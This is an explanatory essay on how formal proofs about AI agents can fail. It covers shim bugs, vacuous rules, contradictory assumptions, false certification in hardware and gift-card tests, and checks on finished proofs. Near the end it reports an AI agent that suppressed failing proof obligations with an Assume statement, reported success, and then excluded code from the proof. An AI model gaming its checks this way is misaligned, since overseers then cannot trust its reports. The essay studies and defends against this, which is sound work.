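Some of these bugs would be expensive in a bill payer. When a Verdi server restarted, it looked for a saved copy of its state. If the operating system couldn't open the file because of a temporary problem, such as a lack of memory, the server started as if no copy existed and lost the effects of its earlier operations. A bill payer with this bug would restart with `spent` at 0 and could pay out another 100.

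Chapar sent updates between servers over a network protocol that can lose or duplicate messages. A duplicate of an old update could overwrite newer data. The developers replied that their guarantee holds as long as the network behaves as their formal model describes. They were right, but the servers still returned wrong data.

Fonseca and colleagues found no shim bugs in IronFleet, which had the fewest unverified components of the three systems. Its developers had proved that every message fits into a network packet, which rules out one of the problems that crashed Verdi. This is only one system, but the result suggests that engineers can narrow the gap between the model and the real system by including more of the code that connects the system to its environment in the proof. The study did not test concurrency within a machine, because none of the three systems ran several threads at once.

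### The objection from the physical world

Some critics think these gaps undermine the whole approach. Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, argues that proofs apply to systems of symbols and never to the world. One example is the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Its engineers used a formal tool to rule out certain failures caused by bugs in the landing software, but they had no proof that the rover would land safely. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and by one analysis software accounts for about 20% of the risk. By those figures, perfect software would reduce the failure rate from 50% to 40%.

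Zac Hatfield-Dodds makes a similar point in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*. A proof that an AI system is safe according to a model of the world does not show that the model is accurate, so the problem remains and "you've just moved it around a bit". Hatfield-Dodds would prefer people to spend the time asking directly what could go wrong.

Young argues in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety* that the limits are fundamental, not just practical. Young shows that even simplified forms of "semantic self-verification" are NP-complete, meaning that no known method solves every case quickly. This matters for rules about what an output means, but not for the spending limit, which involves no judgement of meaning and is easy for a solver to check.

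I think Dickson is right that no theorem about the wrapper can include the bank. How much this matters depends on how much of the world the claim involves. Dickson considers a proof that a DNA sequence is harmless, which would require simulating a human body over years of its life. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell. A commenter on Dickson's post objects that the original proposals included much narrower goals, such as a DNA synthesiser that provably cannot make certain pathogens. To prove that, engineers need to model the machine but not the body. Somebody still has to decide which sequences are dangerous, and the proof won't reveal a mistake in that decision.

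The bill payer is also a narrow case. The spending limit involves only one bank account and the routes by which money can leave it, and the owner can inspect most of this. A small test transfer shows whether the bank reads the amounts as intended. Comparing the bank's statement with the wrapper's log every evening would reveal the fee of 3 and the repeated payment, though only after the money had gone.

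The 2017 study supports this reply more than the objection, because all the bugs were outside the proved protocols. Hatfield-Dodds suggests asking what could go wrong, which is much easier when a proof has narrowed down where to look.

Moon and Varshney add that engineers can audit and repair a gap between the formal model and the running system, however capable the language model becomes. This argument is convincing for a wrong unit or a missing fee, but less so for an unknown flaw in the operating system, which even experts can overlook for years.

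In such cases the owner needs a limit that doesn't depend on the computer. The simplest is to keep only 100 in the account and have the bank refuse overdrafts. Then a fee, a repeated payment or a flipped digit might leave an invoice unpaid, but the total loss could not exceed 100.

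## Proofs that succeed but establish too little

Suppose the verifier accepts the bill payer's proof that every payment above 50 has an approval, the parser passes on only modelled actions, and every payment goes through the wrapper. If the formal model contains no payments above 50, the proved rule is trivially true, and so is the rule "no payment above 50 has an approval". Neither rule restricts what the real program does with a payment of 60.

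### Rules that never apply

Verification researchers call a property vacuous if it is true only because the situation it concerns never arises in the formal model. *What Causes a System to Satisfy a Specification?* gives the standard example: "every request is eventually followed by a grant" holds in a system that never sends requests, because no request is left without a grant.

Vacuous passes are common. *Robust Vacuity for Branching Temporal Logic (2010)* cites Beer and colleagues, who found that typically 20% of specifications passed vacuously in the first verification runs of new hardware designs, and that these passes always pointed to a real problem in the design, the specification or the description of the environment.

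An assumption that no output can satisfy has the same effect on a whole program, because no trace continues past it. If the bill payer had the line `assume n < 0` right after `havoc n`, where n is a non-negative whole number, the verifier would accept the spending limit without any check in the wrapper, and it would also accept `assert false`.

Two reasonable-looking lines can combine into an assumption like this, even though nobody would write it deliberately. In an example from a blog post by Dafny (2023), a search method has no body, and its `ensures` line places the result strictly between the positions `start` and `end`. The caller searches the list [42, 43] for 43 with `start` 0 and `end` 1. No whole number lies strictly between 0 and 1, so Dafny accepts the false assertion that the search found 42.

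Automatic tools can produce many contradictory preconditions. In *Spec-Harness*, Misu, Lopes and colleagues (2026) examined 14,936 specifications of Java methods, generated by language models and older tools, that a verifier had accepted. Of these, 22.7% had no postcondition. One of the older tools, Houdini, starts with a large set of candidate conditions and deletes those that the verifier refutes. The verifier never refutes a precondition, so contradictory ones accumulate. In 90.7% of Houdini's accepted specifications that had a postcondition, the precondition ruled out every valid input. Houdini also had the highest acceptance rate of all the methods tested, so acceptance alone is weak evidence that a specification is useful.

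Checks on running agents can be vacuous too. *Bounded Loops* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) describes a check meant to catch invented legal citations. It searched for citations using a pattern built from the same list of references that it used to validate them. An invented case from an unknown series of law reports didn't match the pattern, so the check never examined it and passed the document.

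### A safety rule about an empty list

The PocketFlow proof includes the rule that every tool call recorded in `tool_calls` is on the approved list. If the formal model never adds anything to `tool_calls`, this rule is true whatever tools the agent uses. Moon and Varshney found this problem in one of their own experiments.

In Moon and Varshney's pipeline, a language model writes the safety property. The model normally receives a description of the interface and a property template, but not the code, a restriction they call an information barrier. If the model had access to the code, it might just write a specification that describes what the code does, which the code would automatically satisfy.

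The barrier was tested by running the pipeline with and without it on both workflows. The template had fields for file paths, tool calls and the step count, which suited the file-reading agent. Access to the code made little difference to that agent's specification, adding only a condition about the history, a more specific starting state and some comments quoting source lines.

The second agent looks up documents. Its code adds each document it reads to a list called `docs_read`, after checking the document against `allowed_docs`. The template had neither field, and the two versions of the specification handled this differently:

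| | Without sight of the code | With sight of the code |
|---|---|---|
| When the agent reads a document | `tool_calls` gains an entry, which must be on the approved list | `tool_calls` stays the same |
| Effect of the rule "every entry is approved" | The agent can read only approved documents | None, because there are no entries |
| Result of the validation gates | Passed | Passed |

Without the code, the language model used `tool_calls` as a stand-in for the list of documents, so its rule restricted the right thing despite the misleading name. With the code, it left `tool_calls` unchanged at every step and added the comment "no tool-allowlist gate in this flow". The comment was accurate, but the specification then had no rule about documents.

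Before the final verification, each specification had to pass three gates:

- The Dafny files must parse and type-check within 30 seconds.
- A gutted proof must fail. The pipeline reduces the inductive invariant to its most basic clause, that the state is well formed, and empties the bodies of the lemmas. If Dafny still accepts the proof, the specification demands too little.
- A seeded error must fail. A language model inserts a plausible modelling mistake into the proof file, and Dafny has to reject the result.

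The empty list passes the first gate because it is legal Dafny. The other two gates test the proof as a whole, which must also establish many other facts, such as that the recorded history has the right length. Gutting the invariant breaks those parts of the proof, so Dafny rejects the gutted proof even though one safety rule is vacuous. The seeded-error test has the same weakness, because a mistake anywhere in the proof file can trigger the rejection.

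Moon and Varshney conclude that the pipeline needs another check, which they call template fitness. It would require each list in a safety rule to be non-empty in some reachable state. Their experiment shows that the gates can miss such a gap, but four runs on two workflows are too few to show how often a language model leaves one.

### Rules that cover too few situations

A rule can also apply in the formal model but only in narrow circumstances. For example, the bounded check found no overspending in ten payments, but an eleventh could break the limit.

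*Pre-QED* (Lim, Tu and colleagues, 2026) criticises OSS-Verify, a large verification project by Anthropic and the company Theorem, for a similar reason. In OSS-Verify, an AI agent proves that existing test programs for open-source libraries never crash. The project covered 239 test programs and found hundreds of bugs. But a typical test program calls the library's functions in one fixed order, so the proof covers only that order.

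Lim and colleagues illustrate this with a small library for reading data in pieces. The test program opens a stream, reads up to 64 bytes once, and closes it. The program never crashes, whatever the data. But the library compares the requested length with the size of the whole stream instead of the number of bytes left. If another program reads 40 bytes twice from a 64-byte stream, the second read goes 16 bytes past the end.

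Lim and colleagues use a remedy that resembles havoc. They write a test program that turns its input into an arbitrary sequence of permitted calls, so a proof about this program covers every program that uses the library correctly. These proofs are harder because they must cover sequences of any length. Lim and colleagues have published their test programs for 29 libraries as open challenges.

### Eight ways to certify a requirement falsely

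Shashank, whose returns-desk study sorted rules into enforced, delegated and broken, separates two questions about any proved requirement: whether the system satisfies the formal version, and whether that version means what the original words mean. A solver can often decide the first question. For the second, no procedure can prove that the meanings match, although an example can show that they differ.

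Shashank lists eight situations in which a proof certifies a requirement falsely. They are grouped by cause here, with examples from the bill payer:

| Cause | Situation | Example | Evidence that reveals it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak properties | The rule never applies, or is true of any system | A rule about payments above 50, when the formal model has none | A proof that the condition never occurs |
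| Weak properties | The rules don't notice a change in the system | The wrapper pays the wrong supplier, and the only rule is the spending limit | An altered system that passes every rule |
| Faulty request | The requirements contradict each other | "Pay every invoice" and "never spend more than 100", when an invoice for 150 arrives | An input for which no response satisfies every rule |
| Faulty request | The request leaves a choice open | Two invoices are due, and there is money for only one | Two permitted runs with the same past and different outputs |
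| Wrong reading | The formal rule differs from the intended meaning | "At most 100" applied to each payment and not to the total | A run that one reading accepts and another rejects |
| Bad assumptions | An assumption restricts the system itself | The proof assumes that `spent` never exceeds 100 | A reachable state in which no input satisfies the assumption |
| Bad assumptions | The rule depends on a black-box component behaving well | The wrapper has no check, and the language model is careful | A violation that disappears when the component obeys its contract |
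| Faulty tools | A solver or the formal model is wrong | Sums wrap around in the C program but not in the formal model | Two solvers disagree, or a replay on the real system gives a different result |

A program can find the evidence for seven of the eight. The exception is a wrong reading, where a program can find a run on which two readings differ, but a person has to decide which is right.

*The Prover Is the Judge* (Philipp, 2026) reports a real case of weak properties. AI agents wrote security software and proved it in the language SPARK, and the verifier accepted all 49,280 proof obligations. But in the code for SSH, a protocol for secure connections, an agent had swapped two fields in the formula that derives encryption keys. The obligations for that code covered only run-time errors such as overflows, so the swap violated none of them. Philipp's team found the mistake when the first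 encrypted packet failed against OpenSSH, an independent implementation.

### The hardware test

Shashank measured false certification on four hardware designs: a queue, an arbiter that shares a resource between users, and two components that pass commands to other devices. Language models translated the written requirements into formal assertions, and a prover checked the assertions against correct and faulty designs. In 244 cases, a faulty design violated a requirement.

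The simplest policy is to accept a requirement when the prover proves the AI-written assertions for it. This policy certified 56 of the 244 violated requirements, or 23%. All 98 AI translations were well formed, but only 44 matched the intended meaning. In one of the other 54, a language model turned the rule that the producer must not add items to a full queue into an assumption. Two of the translation's properties about the queue then held vacuously.

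The Formal Context Protocol certified none of the 244. It compares two independent translations and accepts a requirement only if they agree, given all the other requirements, and the design satisfies every requirement under both. This strictness has a price:

| Policy | Accepted on the correct designs, out of 104 | Wrongly accepted on faulty designs, out of 244 |
|---|---|---|
| Accept if the AI-written assertions are proved | 92 | 56 |
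| Accept if both translations are proved, without comparing them | 77 | 10 |
| Formal Context Protocol | 31 | 0 |

A policy that accepted nothing would also have no false certifications, so the 31 matters as much as the 0. The protocol sends the remaining requirements to a person, and Shashank didn't measure how long that review takes. An earlier version of the protocol made four false certifications on the same designs. Shashank fixed the bug that caused them, but because these designs helped to find it, having no false certifications on them is weaker evidence than having none on new designs.

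### When independent readings agree and are wrong

In the hardware test, all 45 disagreements between the two translations came from a real error in at least one of them. Agreement was a less reliable sign that both were correct, since the translations shared the same misreading in two of the 11 cases where they agreed.

In a test on ten small programming tasks, the protocol's only false certifications came from shared misreadings. One task involved a gift card with a maximum balance of $500 and a $5 bonus for loading $100 or more. The program had to reject "a load that would take it over" the maximum. These rules contradict each other if someone loads $495.01 onto an empty card. Read literally, they require the program to accept the load, but the bonus then brings the balance to $500.01.

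Both translations counted the bonus towards the limit, which removes the contradiction. The three programs, written separately by Claude Haiku, Sonnet and Opus, did the same. The protocol therefore certified three violations of the literal rule, one in each program. Across all ten tasks there were 33 violations, and the programs' own tests caught none of them.

Whether this is an error depends on what the shop wanted. Counting the bonus is sensible, and many shop owners would probably choose it. But nobody asked the owner, and the certificate didn't show that there had been a choice. A stronger proof wouldn't have helped, since Shashank later proved the three programs correct under the shared reading for call sequences of every length.

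To fix this, Shashank asked another language model to give each ambiguous phrase the reading the others had missed. This removed the three false certifications but also withheld 12 of 87 correct ones. A later version withheld only three correct ones. Shashank designed both versions after seeing the failure, so they need a test on new tasks. All the readers were Claude models, which may be more likely to share mistakes than people or models from different companies.

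### Checks on a finished proof

Most of these problems are easy to look for once a proof exists. A reader can start by checking that each rule's trigger is reachable. For a rule about entries in `tool_calls`, this means using a model checker to search for a trace in which the list has an entry. If the checker proves that no such trace exists, the rule is vacuous. For the two-step account, the reader can write the trace by hand, because Propose(60) followed by Confirm produces a payment. It also helps to run the same actions through the real program, since a trace in the formal model may have no counterpart there.

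Some verifiers can search for contradictory assumptions automatically. With the option `--warn-contradictory-assumptions`, Dafny warns when it completes a proof without using the statement it was supposed to prove. Dafny reports that the analysis can add about 30% to verification time and may miss some cases. For formalised mathematics, *Beyond LLM Judge (2026)* describes a similar test that replaces the goal with a meaningless one and checks whether the proof still works. The test was a response to a theorem whose formal version had contradictory assumptions but looked faithful when translated back into English.

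Both tests would probably miss the empty list. A proof that every entry is approved does use its goal, because it relies on the goal being about entries and on there being none. The reader therefore still needs to look for a trace in which the rule applies.

The next check is to break the wrapper on purpose, with at least one change for every rule, and confirm that the proof of that particular rule fails. For example, deleting the comparison with 100 should make the proof of the spending limit fail. This check would have exposed the problem with the document agent, because deleting the agent's check on documents would have left the rule about `tool_calls` proved. Some changes are harmless, such as replacing ≤ 100 with < 101 for whole numbers, and the proof should still succeed after those.

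It helps if someone else chooses the changes. Bhardwaj and colleagues repaired their agent checks until none of 209 deliberately damaged results passed. They then froze the checks and tried a new kind of damage, and 23.3% of the newly damaged results passed.

The reader should also list every assumption, including preconditions, axioms, unproved declarations of external code and parts that the verifier skips. This matters most when an AI agent wrote the proof. Philipp's agent used an `Assume` statement to suppress failing obligations and reported success. After Philipp's team banned that, the agent excluded code from the proof instead. The team couldn't ban all exclusions, because code that handles network connections has to be outside the proof.

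A text search for "assume" finds some assumptions but can miss others. *TLA-Verus (2026)* gives an example in which a macro, a named piece of code that the compiler expands, hides `assume(false)`, and the verifier still reports "0 errors". *Vero (2026)*, a test of AI agents on verified software, protects its grading by restoring the original specification before checking and allowing only axioms on a fixed list. An owner could do the same with a saved copy of the rules. For each assumption that remains, the owner needs to know who makes sure it is true. In the Dafny bill payer, for example, `requires spent <= 100` is an assumption about every caller of `Round`.

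Finally, the reader can compare independent formal versions of each rule. Two people or language models each write one without seeing the code or each other's work, and a solver looks for a run that one version accepts and the other rejects. For the rule "the amount spent never exceeds 100 without an approval", one version might let a single approval cover all later payments, while the other requires a new approval each time. The solver could then produce a run in which the owner approves a payment of 150 and the wrapper makes a second payment of 150 the next day. The owner can decide whether the second payment should be allowed without knowing any logic.
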